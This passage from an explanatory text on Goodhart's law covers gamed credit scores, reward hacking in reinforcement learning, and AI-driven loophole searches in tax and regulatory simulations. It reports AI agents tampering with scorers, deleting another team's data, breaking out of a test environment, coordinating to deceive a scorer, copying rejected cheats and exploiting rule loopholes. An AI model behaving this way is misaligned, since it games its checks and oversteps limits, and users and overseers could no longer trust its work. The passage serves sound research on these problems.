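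A good cut-off is much harder to find when there are many covariates and arbitrary costs. According to Björkegren and colleagues, Hardt's group proved that designing a nearly optimal rule is in general NP-hard, so no known method can solve large cases in a reasonable time. Hardt's group also found an efficient method for certain kinds of cost.

Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced a broader framework in 2020 called performative prediction. It covers any situation in which acting on a prediction changes the outcomes or data it was about, whether or not anybody is gaming. A lender that expects a borrower to default might charge more interest and so cause the default. Danielsson's banks, which all sell the assets that a risk model rates as dangerous, are another example. Perdomo's group examined when a forecaster can deal with such shifts by retraining, which means repeatedly refitting the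 formula to the latest data.

### Does retraining solve the problem?

Retraining works well in Hennessy and Goodhart's model because every applicant has the same costs. If everyone shifts x by 0.3, a statistician who refits the formula to the altered data will find the same slope and an intercept 0.18 lower, so one round of retraining makes the right correction. With proportional costs, refitting changes the slope from 0.6 to 0.46, then 0.49, then 0.48. The points for x are 30 per cent too high in the first round, 5 per cent too low in the second and 1 per cent too high in the third. But the lender has to make a round of bad loans, and wait to see who repays them, before it can correct anything.

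Retraining can fail completely when some applicants can change their behaviour much more than others. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2023), in *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, simulated a formula with three covariates. The covariate that predicted best in the clean data was also the easiest to fake. Some people could shift their behaviour ten times as far as others. An ordinary regression had an average squared error of 0.27 on the clean data and 3,961 once people responded. Refitting it to the latest data made it nearly ignore the easily faked covariate. People then stopped faking that covariate, so the next refit relied on it heavily again. After a thousand rounds, the error was still swinging between about 565 and 11,612. A strategy-robust formula had an error of 1.94 from the start.

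The outcome depends on which data the lender keeps. In an earlier version of the same simulation, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight refitted the formula to the data from all previous rounds together (*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, 2020). The error fell to 626, then 8.4, then 4.4, and came close to the strategy-robust result after a thousand rounds. They chose the simulation's numbers to show how standard methods can fail, so the results don't indicate how often those methods do fail. With costs estimated from the Kenyan experiment, simulated retraining nearly matched the strategy-robust formula after about four rounds but then got worse, slightly for income and more seriously for intelligence.

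### Unequal applicants and uncertain costs

Differences between applicants also undermine the simple correction to the intercept. If half the applicants have c = 2 and half have c = 0.5, with a slope of 0.6, the first group inflates its scores by 0.18 and the second by 0.72. Lowering the intercept by the average, 0.45, makes the first group's scores 0.27 too low and the second group's 0.27 too high. The average score is accurate, but a good applicant who is bad at gaming may rank below a worse one who is good at it, and the lender cannot tell from the scores which is which.

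A strategy-robust formula therefore has to adjust its weights as well as lower the intercept. It usually gives less weight to behaviours that some people can change much more easily than others. In Kenya these were generally the behaviours that were easy to change on average, such as texting, so the formula relied less on texts. But if a behaviour is easier for good borrowers to change than for bad ones, a change in it helps to identify the good borrowers, and the formula may give it more weight.

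A lender will not know the costs exactly either. In the example with one covariate, a lender that assumes c = 2 when the true cost is 1 will subtract 0.18 from scores that applicants have inflated by 0.36, which halves the error. But a lender that assumes c = 1 when the true cost is 4 will subtract 0.36 from scores inflated by 0.09, and would have done better to leave the formula unchanged. The correction helps as long as the assumed cost is more than half the true one. In the 2023 simulation, doubling the assumed costs and ignoring how the covariates interacted raised the strategy-robust formula's error from 1.94 to 10.8, still far below 3,961.

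The difficulty of manipulating a behavior can also change. A service that sends texts automatically would make a formula based on texting much easier to game, and the lender would have to measure the difficulty again. Experiments are expensive, so Björkegren and colleagues also asked 171 people, including researchers and online workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond to payments. The guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured difficulty. In simulations, a formula based on the guesses predicted income clearly better than the ordinary formula did, and predicted intelligence about equally well.

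All these models assume that altering the data never makes a person more likely to repay. Björkegren and colleagues mention the student who studies to beat an exam and learns the subject as a result. Likewise, a borrower who pays off a credit card to improve a score may become a safer customer. A lender that treats every such change as manipulation will reward it too little, which weakens an incentive that benefits both lender and borrower.

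The lender must also keep to the formula it has published. Once applicants have responded to a formula that gives their data little weight, the data are more reliable, and the lender could predict better by giving the data more weight. But if applicants expect that change, they will manipulate their data more. Frankel and Kartik, in *Improving Information*, suggest that a search engine or a government may be able to commit itself to such a formula, but that competing lenders will end up using whichever formula predicts best after applicants have responded. A bank that kept the lower weight would risk losing its best customers to a rival that raised it. On this view, more accurate lending might require government policy or an agreement among lenders.

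## Reinforcement-learning agents with imperfect rewards

The borrowers in the lending models know exactly what it would cost to alter each figure and what they would gain. A reinforcement-learning program has to learn the effects of its actions by trial and error. It takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and gradually comes to favour the actions that earn the most. It may learn incorrectly how its actions lead to reward and collect less than it could. It may also earn a high reward without doing what its designer wants, because designers often have to use a proxy reward, which only approximates their goal.

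### A dog and a barometer

*Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning* (Ashton, 2020) introduces a small problem in which a program can be wrong about which actions earn it the most reward. The program plays a dog in a Scottish house that must decide whether to wear a coat on its walk. At each step it receives a description of its situation, called the state, which here consists of the reading on a barometer and the weather outside the window. It then chooses one of four actions: wait, press a button on the barometer, leave with the coat, or leave without it. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, and training is a search for the policy that collects the most reward.

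| Reward for leaving | Rain on the walk | Sun on the walk |
|---|---|---|
| With the coat | 4 | −8 |
| Without the coat | −8 | 8 |

Waiting or pressing the button reduces the dog's reward by 1 each time. Air pressure is equally likely to be high or low in each period. High pressure is followed by sun in the next period 90 per cent of the time, and low pressure by rain equally often. The barometer shows the pressure correctly 90 per cent of the time, unless the dog has just pressed the button, which sets the reading to "high" whatever the pressure. Pressing the button changes the reading but not the weather, so this is a case of the causal mechanism.

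After a genuine high reading, the chance of sun on the walk is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and leaving without the coat earns 5.12 on average. After a genuine low reading, leaving with the coat earns 1.84. After the dog presses the button, sun and rain are equally likely, so leaving without the coat earns nothing on average. The best policy is to wait for a genuine high reading, which takes one extra period on average and so earns 4.12. A dog that presses the button whenever the reading is low, and then leaves without its coat, earns 2.06.

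Ashton trained two standard algorithms, DQN and A2C, on the problem ten times each. With the pressure hidden, DQN learned to press the button in all ten runs and earned a mean reward of 2.05, while A2C learned to wait in all ten and earned 4.15. When Ashton included the true pressure in the state, DQN found the best policy in all ten runs and A2C in only seven, so DQN wasn't simply the weaker learner.

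In another version, pressure tended to persist from one period to the next, so the weather outside gave the dog a second clue. A2C learned to wait when the reading was low and the weather fine, and to follow the barometer otherwise, and it earned 3.58. DQN still pressed the button in every run and earned 0.87. It did worse than before, presumably because the pressure was now likely to stay low after a low reading, so a dog that pressed the button and went out without its coat usually got wet.

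Ashton conjectures that the difference comes from the data each algorithm learns from. DQN learns from random batches of stored experiences. Each record holds a state, an action and the result, but not the previous action, so genuine high readings are mixed with those the button produced. Suppose a quarter of the stored high readings came from the button. Leaving without the coat on a high reading then appears to earn 0.75 × 5.12 = 3.84. Pressing the button appears to be worth 2.84 after its penalty, more than the 1.84 for wearing the coat, although it actually loses 1. A2C learns only from the policy it is currently following, so if that policy never presses the button, all its high readings are genuine.

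This explanation is plausible, but Ashton didn't test it, for instance by removing DQN's store of experiences. The two algorithms also differ in other ways, and DQN trained for 100,000 episodes while A2C trained for 20,000. Neither could remember its earlier steps when choosing an action. A program that could remember pressing the button would have the information it needs to ignore the reading, and Ashton suggests trying a network of that kind. The experiment shows that a widely used algorithm can make this mistake, but it is weak evidence about today's AI agents, which usually work with a record of what they have just done.

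The dog's reward is also exactly right, since more reward means a better walk, and the dog itself loses by pressing the button. In reward hacking, the program earns a high reward while the designer loses. A better learning algorithm would correct the dog's mistake, but it may make reward hacking worse.

### Why more training can lower the true reward

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues studied when Goodhart's law affects reinforcement-learning agents in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They trained programs on a proxy reward and measured how the true reward, which reflects what the designer wants, changed as they increased the optimisation pressure.

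Karwowski and colleagues varied the optimisation pressure by controlling how random the program's choices were. In one of their two methods, the program picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/α), where Q is the most reward it could still collect after taking that action. If two actions have Q equal to 1 and 0, the program picks the better one 73 per cent of the time when α is 1, and more than 99.99 per cent of the time when α is 0.1. The researchers define optimisation pressure as e^(−α), which runs from 0 for a program that acts at random to 1 for one that always takes the best action according to the proxy.

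In a simple example, a cleaning robot divides its time between standing idle, cleaning under the furniture and cleaning the open floor. Its owner values a full day of cleaning under the furniture at 2, a day of cleaning the open floor at 1 and a day of idleness at 0. The proxy reward comes from a camera that mostly sees the open floor, so it swaps the values of the two cleaning tasks.

| Stage of training | Idle | Under furniture | Open floor | Proxy reward | True reward |
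|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random behaviour | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| No idle time left | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| Best by the proxy | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

The robot raises the proxy fastest by replacing idle time with work on the open floor, which also benefits the owner. Once no idle time remains, it can only raise the proxy by taking time away from the furniture. Each further gain in the proxy then brings an equal loss to the owner, who ends up no better off than with a robot that acted at random.

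Karwowski and colleagues describe the general case geometrically. They represent a policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later actions counting for less. The possible points fill a solid with flat faces, whose corners are policies that involve no randomness. Total reward is a weighted sum of the coordinates, so each reward function rises fastest in one fixed direction. Training on the proxy moves the point roughly in the proxy's direction until it hits a face, and then along that face. If the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees and training starts inside the solid, the true reward must rise at first. But the path turns at every new face, and after a turn the true reward may fall. Each later stretch of the path points further from the proxy's direction, so the risk of a fall grows with optimization pressure.

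In this example, an hour under the furniture is worth the same to the owner throughout, and the fall happens because the robot runs out of harmless ways to raise its score. The earlier illustration of the extremal mechanism instead depended on a curved relationship, x − x²/20.

To find out how common such falls are, Karwowski and colleagues generated small artificial worlds. Some were grids, a few of them with a cliff, while others were branching trees or had random rules and up to 512 states. In each world they drew two reward functions at random, treated one as the true reward, and mixed in more and more of the other to make ten proxies. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. That figure includes every fall, however slight, and depends on the mix of worlds and rewards, so it isn't an estimate for real systems. But it suggests that the effect isn't limited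 to a few badly designed rewards. Programs that gave most weight to immediate reward were less affected.

### Stopping early

Designers could try to avoid the fall by finding a safer proxy, but there are limits to that. Karwowski and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Skalse and others that, in any environment and for any true reward, no non-trivial proxy is guaranteed to be unhackable. Their own remedy is to stop training early, which requires the designer to name the largest angle, θ, that might separate the proxy from the true reward. Training should stop as soon as

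proxy reward gained / distance moved < sin θ × fastest possible rate of gain

where the distance is measured in the space of action frequencies. For the robot, the angle between the rewards is 60 degrees, and sin 60° is 0.87. While the robot is using up its idle time, the proxy rises at the fastest possible rate. When it begins to take time from the furniture, the proxy rises half as fast. Since 0.5 is less than 0.87, training stops with the owner's reward at 1.33, its highest point on the path.

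If the true reward lies within θ of the proxy, it provably won't fall before the rule stops training. If the proxy's gains per unit of distance also shrink as training goes on, which Karwowski and colleagues expect of most algorithms, no other stopping point on the path has a better worst case. But the guarantee requires θ to be at least as large as the actual angle. A designer who wrongly believed the robot's angle was at most 25 degrees would compare 0.5 with 0.42, let training continue, and lose everything the owner had gained.

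Caution also reduces the reward. If the camera's proxy had been exactly right and the designer had still allowed for 60 degrees, the robot would have stopped at 1.67 instead of 2, a loss of 17 per cent. In the experiments the rule prevented every fall in true reward, but it gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. It gave up less when the angle was small. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

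It would also be difficult to apply to a large system, because the number of corners grows exponentially with the number of states. A world with 20 states and three actions already has about 3.5 billion corners, so Karwowski and colleagues used an approximation even in their small worlds. A designer could estimate θ by having experts judge the true reward directly, which is expensive but requires far fewer judgements than training does.

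### Reward models and their errors

Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, so developers of language models have asked people to compare answers and trained a second program, the reward model, to predict their preferences. They then train the language model to earn high scores from the reward model. These scores are most reliable for answers like the ones people compared, but training moves the language model towards other kinds of answer.

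Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effects of training language models on imperfect rewards in *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* (2023). They couldn't ask people to judge every stage of training, so they used a fixed "gold standard" reward in place of human judgement. They trained reward models to imitate it, trained language models on those imitations, and checked the results against the gold standard. As Karwowski and colleagues summarise it, performance rose and then fell, but less markedly when the reward model was larger or had more data. The "scaling laws" describe how this overoptimisation varies with size and data.

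The finding suggested that developers could reduce the problem with bigger reward models and more comparisons. Later work suggests that this is only a partial solution. Karwowski and colleagues found the same rise and fall in environments with no language model and no learned reward. The cause there was geometric, and more data would help only by bringing the proxy closer to the true reward. The outcome also depends on how often a proxy makes very large errors. Many AI agents now use tools and are evaluated by automated tests, so an agent may be able to edit a test as well as exploit its mistakes.

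One recent remedy is to give the reward less weight where it is uncertain. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) trains several estimates of each action's value and collects several ratings of it. The program discounts the reward where the estimates or the ratings disagree. Singha reports up to 93.6 per cent fewer incidents of reward hacking, but only in simple simulations with synthetic raters. The method assumes that large errors in the reward come with disagreement. If all the raters like being flattered, they will agree in rating a flattering answer highly, and their ratings will not lead the program to discount the reward.

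### Effort on measured and unmeasured work

Economists had studied a human version of this problem long before. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that people with several tasks shift their effort from the hard-to-measure tasks to the easy-to-measure ones. The employment office staff in Campbell's example did something similar when they concentrated on the clients they could place quickly.

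Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the result to AI. Their agent has a limited amount of computation to divide among several qualities of its work, with diminishing returns to each, and the evaluation covers only some of them. The agent behaves as if it gave each quality the following weight:

measured quality: λ × evaluator's weight + (1 − λ) × designer's weight

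unmeasured quality: (1 − λ) × designer's weight

Here λ, a number between 0 and 1, represents how much the evaluation, rather than the designer's goals, drives the agent's behaviour. Suppose a coding agent has 100 units of effort to divide between passing tests, which the evaluator measures, and making the code easy to maintain, which nobody measures. Each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it, and all the weights are 1.

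| λ | Effort on passing tests | Effort on maintainability | Total quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 0.9 | 99 | 1 | 10.9 |

Wang and Huang prove that whenever λ is above 0 and the evaluation omits some qualities, the agent never puts more effort into those qualities than the designer would choose, and the total result is worse than it could be. This holds for any training method that fits the model. They conclude that reward hacking is a structural feature of training and that fixing individual bugs will not remove it.

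That is a reasonable conclusion about neglect, but it applies less to cheating, because the agent in the example really does write code that passes the tests. Some of the further claims are also weaker than the main proof. Wang and Huang state that a measured quality gets too much effort whenever the evaluator gives it more weight than the designer does, but this isn't always true. For example, a designer might care equally about accuracy, politeness and brevity, while the evaluator doubles the weight on accuracy, multiplies the weight on politeness by ten and ignores brevity. With λ at 0.5 and square-root returns, politeness takes so much effort that accuracy gets 7 per cent of the total instead of a third.

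They also argue that hacking must get worse as agents acquire more tools. Each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking, so the number of qualities to check grows roughly with the square of the number of tools, and evaluators can't keep up. If there is one quality for each tool and one for each pair, 5 tools give 15 qualities and 50 tools give 1,275. An evaluator who measures two qualities per tool covers 67 per cent of them with 5 tools and 8 per cent with 50.

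The fall in coverage is a concern, but in Wang and Huang's own model it needn't increase the damage. With equal weights, square-root returns and λ at 0.5, total quality falls short of the best possible by 3.8 per cent with 5 tools and by 3.0 per cent with 50. This is because the model's agent still pursues the unmeasured qualities in the right proportions, and when hardly anything is measured, those proportions determine most of what it does. Concluding that more tools mean more hacking requires a further assumption, perhaps that training on a few measured qualities makes the agent neglect the others more. Wang and Huang ran no experiments, but they suggest giving the same AI model more tools to see whether its unmeasured work deteriorates.

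Finally, they conjecture that an agent above some level of capability will gain more from weakening the evaluation than from doing more work. They name the two regimes after Goodhart and Campbell, and acknowledge that they have not proved that such a threshold exists.

### How often current agents cheat

Agents already interfere with their evaluations. The most recent comparison of how often they do so is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the design. The scenarios belong to 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose,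 or crosses a boundary it should have respected. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared cache, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8 per cent |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1 per cent |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1 per cent |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1 per cent |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0 per cent |
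| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1 per cent |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6 per cent |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9 per cent |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8 per cent |

The gap between the top and the bottom of this table is far too large to be due to chance. The order near the top is much less certain, since Claude Opus 5.5's uncertainty range runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. The spread also counts against a fatalistic reading of Wang and Huang, because all these developers train their models with imperfect evaluations, yet some developers' agents cheat dozens of times as often as others'.

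An agent that scores 4 per cent may cheat more or less often on a company's work, because real tasks may offer more or fewer chances to cheat than the scenarios Gray Swan's researchers wrote. The score is also an average, so a model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 scores the same as a model that cheats once in every 25 runs in every scenario. A user could guard against the first model's cheating by keeping it away from one kind of task. The score also doesn't measure how much harm the cheating would do or show whether a flawed reward in training caused it.

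Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, which avoids one of the problems that spoiled older benchmarks. According to Faisal, it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

Any measured rate of cheating depends on how well cheating is detected. NIST, the American standards agency, used software to search transcripts for cheating and had people confirm what it found, but warned that the software may have missed cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in its tasks and automatically detects when an agent takes one. The count is reliable for those shortcuts, though an agent may still find others. Reading what the agent writes as it works can also help. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes a finding by Kunvar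 Thaman that 72 per cent of reward hacking episodes included an explicit rationale. A monitor that relied on those rationales would presumably miss many of the rest.

Undetected cheating also distorts measurements of what models can do. Britain's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all its capability evaluations. A model that exploits a flaw in a hard task may appear to have a skill it lacks. An official could then wrongly conclude that the model is dangerous.

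Rates for single agents don't show what happens when agents can see one another's work. Faisal reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board as they looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

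*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on how cheating spreads among agents, using 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents shared a record of their team's submissions and knew that the team would accept any work that passed the visible tests. When the record was empty, 33 per cent cheated, but 94 per cent did so after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on a different problem with an empty record, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen nothing.

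Reynaert and Sallee suspected that European car makers may have been emboldened by how many others were gaming the fuel test. Although fear of punishment might have restrained the car makers, most of Vaid's agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected, and 34 per cent cheated after an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down. A developer who catches one agent cheating may therefore have to delete the cheat from the shared record, because other agents can still copy it if it is only marked as wrong.

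## Learning agents in simulated tax and regulatory systems

Programs that find flaws in their own rewards might also find flaws in a tax or regulation before a government adopts it. Several research groups have tried this in simulations, where loopholes do no real harm. They follow Lucas's advice to work out how people would react to a new policy, but they do it by letting simulated agents learn through trial and error instead of deriving the reactions from theory.

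### Workers and a tax planner that learn together

The best-known early attempt was *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), from the software company Salesforce. It simulates a small economy in which four workers move around a grid, gather wood and stone, trade with one another and build houses for coins. More skilled workers earn more per house. Each run lasts ten tax years. At the start of each year another program, the planner, sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, and at the end of the year the workers share the tax revenue equally.

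Both sides learn by reinforcement. A worker's reward rises with its coins and falls with the labour it does. The planner can observe what the workers own and trade but not how skilled they are, and its reward is a measure of social welfare. One of the measures was

social welfare = equality × total coins

where equality is 1 if all the workers have the same and 0 if one of them has everything. Suppose two workers end up with 300 and 100 coins. Equality is 0.5, so welfare is 200. If a tax leaves them with 220 and 140, they have produced 10 per cent less between them, but equality rises to 0.78 and welfare to 280. The choice of measure matters a great deal, as *Analyzing Micro-Founded General Equilibrium Models with Many Agents using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out, because the planner's reward is itself only an indicator of what a society wants.

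Training the workers and the planner at once is unstable because whenever one changes its behaviour, the best choice for the other changes too. A worker that has barely learned to build may also lose so much to a random high tax that it stops working. In an earlier version of the study, *The AI Economist* (2020), the researchers therefore trained the workers without taxes first, then introduced taxes under a cap that rose gradually from 10 to 100 per cent. They also kept the planner's choices fairly random so that the workers encountered many tax schedules.

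### Moving income between tax years

The high-income workers learned to alternate between years of high and low earnings, though nobody had programmed them to. Doing so saves tax when the tax rate falls as income rises, as two made-up schedules show.

| Tax schedule | Tax on 100 coins in each of two years | Tax on 200 coins one year and none the next |
|---|---|---|
| 40 per cent on the first 100 coins, 20 per cent above | 80 | 60 |
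| 20 per cent on the first 100 coins, 40 per cent above | 40 | 60 |

The researchers saw the alternation under the planner's schedule and under a standard one from economic theory, both of which had lower rates on some high incomes. They did not see it under a version of the American federal schedule, whose rates rise with income.

These workers could change how much they worked and when, but they could not misreport their income, because the simulation recorded it exactly. Spanish firms near the auditors' threshold, by contrast, seem to have responded mainly by filing false reports. A planner trained on workers that cannot misreport income learns nothing about how its tax would perform if workers tried to evade it.

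### How good was the learned tax?

The standard schedule came from a formula that Saez, who later studied bunching in America, published in 2001:

tax rate at a given income = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e)

Here G is the weight society gives to people above that income, a describes how incomes are distributed around it, and e is the elasticity of income. If G is 0.5 and a is 2, an elasticity of 0.87 gives a rate of 22 per cent and an elasticity of 3 gives 8 per cent.

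In a one-step economy that fits the formula's assumptions, the planner learned almost the same schedule as the formula gives. In the four-worker economy, the planner beat the formula by 12 per cent on equality times total coins and by 8 per cent on a measure that gives more weight to low-income workers. With ten workers, the gains were 8.6 and 2 per cent.

Zheng and colleagues attribute the gains largely to trade between workers, which the formula leaves out. When the tax on the most skilled builder rose, that builder bought less wood and stone, so the gatherers earned less although their own tax rates had not changed. An ordinary regression on the simulated incomes put the elasticity at about 0.87, but the formula produced the highest welfare with an elasticity of about 3. The 2020 version used a regression estimate and reported a larger gain of 16 per cent. The later version used the elasticity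 that worked best in the formula, which may explain some of the difference.

The researchers also tried one learned schedule on people. Groups of four Americans, recruited online and paid according to their results, played a simplified game without trading. The learned schedule did about as well as Saez's formula on equality times total coins, and better on a measure weighted towards poorer players. The evidence that the schedule could work outside the simulation is modest, because the researchers had picked it from several candidates and divided its income brackets by three to suit slower human players. Some players trapped others in corners or blocked their way to resources, which the simulated workers had not learned to do.

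### Later tax simulations

*Science Advances* published the final version of Zheng and colleagues' AI Economist paper in 2022, and the project is now mainly of historical interest. In *Large Legislative Models*, Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues (2024) replaced everything the planner observed with constant values and found that the planner performed just as well. A fixed schedule would therefore have worked as well in that economy as a planner that could react to events. In two of three other simulated worlds, a simple algorithm matched or beat the AI Economist's method by mostly repeating the best policy found so far and occasionally trying another.

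*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to simulate up to 100 workers, with incomes and backgrounds based on American census data, and another instance to set their taxes. Welfare reached 90 per cent of the best possible level when this planner changed taxes every 128 steps, but only 62 per cent when it changed them every 8. Workers needed about 120 steps to adjust to a new tax, so a planner that changed taxes sooner judged each schedule by how workers behaved before they had adjusted. It is unclear whether the system improved on Saez's formula, because the paper's abstract reports higher welfare than under the formula, while its introduction reports only similar welfare.

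*TaxAgent* (2025) describes another planner based on a language model, and *Hierarchical Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (2026) extends the approach to several governments at once. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that the AI Economist's lead depends on the choice of welfare measure and on people being able to respond only through the actions in the model.

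### Old rules without their amendments

Language models can write plans in ordinary prose, so they are not limited to a short list of moves. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, used this ability to search for loopholes. They built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems covering areas such as finance, healthcare and immigration. For 32 of them, they took real rules with well-documented loopholes and removed regulators' later amendments, which served as an answer key. Another 20 systems have planted loopholes of familiar types, and the last 20 place the same loopholes in invented worlds, such as a magical academy.

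The model in training receives the rules and a table of points for different outcomes, and writes a plan to score as many points as possible. Liu and colleagues never asked it to look for loopholes. A second language model, Gemini-3-flash, simulates the consequences. It identifies which actions from a fixed list the plan involves, applies a written description of what each action leads to, and adds up the points. The model in training receives neither the list nor the description.

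In each round the model writes six plans. A plan that breaks a rule added in an earlier round earns nothing. For the others,

reward = eligibility + rank

where eligibility is 1 if the plan beats the best score so far and 0.5 if it doesn't, and rank is a number from 0 to 1 that compares the plan with the other permitted plans in the round. Training then makes the model more likely to write plans like those that earned more than the round's average.

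After each round, Gemini-3-flash writes a new rule, or patch, to close every loophole that a plan has exploited. The patches are added to the planning model's instructions for the next round, so it can earn a high reward only by finding a loophole they don't cover. The main experiment ran for ten rounds, or 60 plans per rule system.

### What the search found

Liu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with three other ways of using the same 60 plans. A loophole counts as found if at least one plan exploits the weakness that a missing amendment closed. Precision is the share of discovered strategies that match an amendment.

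| Method | Historical loopholes found (per cent) | Precision on historical rules (per cent) | Planted loopholes found, realistic setting (per cent) | Planted loopholes found, invented worlds (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 plans at once, no feedback | 53.75 | 84.34 | 44.15 | 60.60 |
| Repeated prompting with patches, no training | 42.81 | 79.32 | 46.46 | 50.92 |
| Evolutionary search, which combines and alters good plans | 53.44 | 78.73 | 52.39 | 59.49 |
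| Reinforcement learning | 61.25 | 90.85 | 51.95 | 52.10 |

Reinforcement learning found the most loopholes in the historical rules, but the untrained model found almost 88 per cent as many just by writing 60 plans. The model could therefore find most of these loopholes before any training. Four other models found between 46 and 52 per cent after the same training.

Ordinary safeguards did little to stop the search. The model often refused when the researchers directly asked it to hack a system, but almost never when they asked it for a high score. When asked whether the loopholes it had found were exploitative, it flagged only 37 per cent. Making penalties up to 20 times larger delayed the first discovery but hardly changed how many loopholes the model eventually found.

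### Can the scores be trusted?

Gemini-3-flash simulated the consequences, wrote the patches and judged which plans matched which amendments, so an error at one stage could recur at the others. Liu and colleagues had people check 100 of these matching judgements, and 93 agreed with the final human verdict. Of the 50 pairs the model labelled as matches, 3 were wrong, and it missed 4 matches among the 50 pairs it rejected. This suggests that individual judgements were fairly reliable, although the two people who labelled each pair agreed only 83 per cent of the time. Long plans may also get too much credit, since in one rule system a single plan matched nine of the ten amendments.

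People also checked how the simulator had translated 64 plans into actions. Both checkers accepted the translation for 81 per cent of the plans, or 74 per cent excluding those in which the simulator found no action. A model could earn rewards by exploiting translation errors instead of the rules. To test for this, the researchers showed the model pairs of plans and asked which one the simulator would score higher. It was right 54 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. This doesn't rule out that the model exploited the errors, because reinforcement learning can favour whatever the simulator overrates without making the model able to answer questions about it.

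The model may also have read about the historical loopholes, because Liu and colleagues built the rule systems from news reports, forums and policy documents that had described these loopholes. Reinforcement learning had no advantage on the planted loopholes, which the model could not have read about in the same form, and did clearly worse than 60 untrained plans in the invented worlds. Liu and colleagues instead attribute these results to each system having one concentrated weakness, which leaves little to find once a search has hit on it. They argue that a search that keeps adapting does better on real rules.

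Memory alone can't explain the results, because the untrained model found 61 per cent of the planted loopholes in newly invented worlds. Training on the historical rules also helped elsewhere. At its best point, a model trained on them beat models trained directly on the planted loopholes by more than 15 percentage points, though picking the best point afterwards inflates the result. The researchers also report that in a system based on American drug patents, the model's discoveries followed the order of real reforms from 2003 and 2013 and then matched bills that Congress has not passed. That could reflect good reasoning about the rules or familiarity with the debate over them. Rules amended after the model's training data ended would provide a cleaner test.

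### Patches that never finish the job

Liu and colleagues continued the cycle for 100 rounds in five of the historical systems. The model kept finding new loopholes throughout, 219 in total, and the rule books gained 198 patches. Many of the later loopholes used the same trick as earlier ones in wording that sounded more compliant, because the patches had often banned a visible feature of a plan without removing the reason for it.

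The officials who supposedly paid for dead cobras would have had the same trouble. They could have refused farmed cobras, then cobras from other districts, but people would have kept looking for new schemes as long as the reward was for dead cobras rather than for a cobra-free district.

Still, patching seems to have limited how much a loophole was worth, although it never ended the search. In all five systems the model reached its best score by round 50, and in three of them by round 12. The pass rate in the last round was zero in four systems and 17 per cent in the fifth. Liu and colleagues are more worried that patching pushes the search towards loopholes that are harder to detect. The Bank of England had a similar worry when it decided to tolerate the bill leak, which it could at least measure.

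Liu and colleagues suggest that governments could run such searches on a draft rule and fix what they find before the rule takes effect. They stress that the output would be a list of hypotheses for experts to check, not legal advice. An official could start cheaply by asking an untrained model for 60 plans. But finding no loopholes would be weak evidence that none exist, because even after 100 rounds the search had missed between 20 and 70 per cent of the known loopholes in each of the five systems. Companies subject to the rule could also run the search, and they would need only one loophole that works.

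### Fixed thresholds and launderers who learn

People can also game a regulator's rules without seeing them, if they can watch how it enforces them. Ni, Zheng and Birge (2026), in *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate*, model money launderers who notice which accounts the authorities freeze and infer how suspicious an account has to look to be frozen. They can then split large transfers, change the timing, use other routes or open new accounts. For example, if a bank freezes every account that moves more than £10,000 in a day, a launderer who has lost a few accounts will soon move £9,000 a day instead.

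Ni and colleagues measure a policy by its regret, which is its losses from missed laundering and false alarms minus the losses under the best single policy chosen in hindsight. Under a fixed threshold, regret grows at least in proportion to time, because launderers need to learn the threshold only once to profit from it in every later period.

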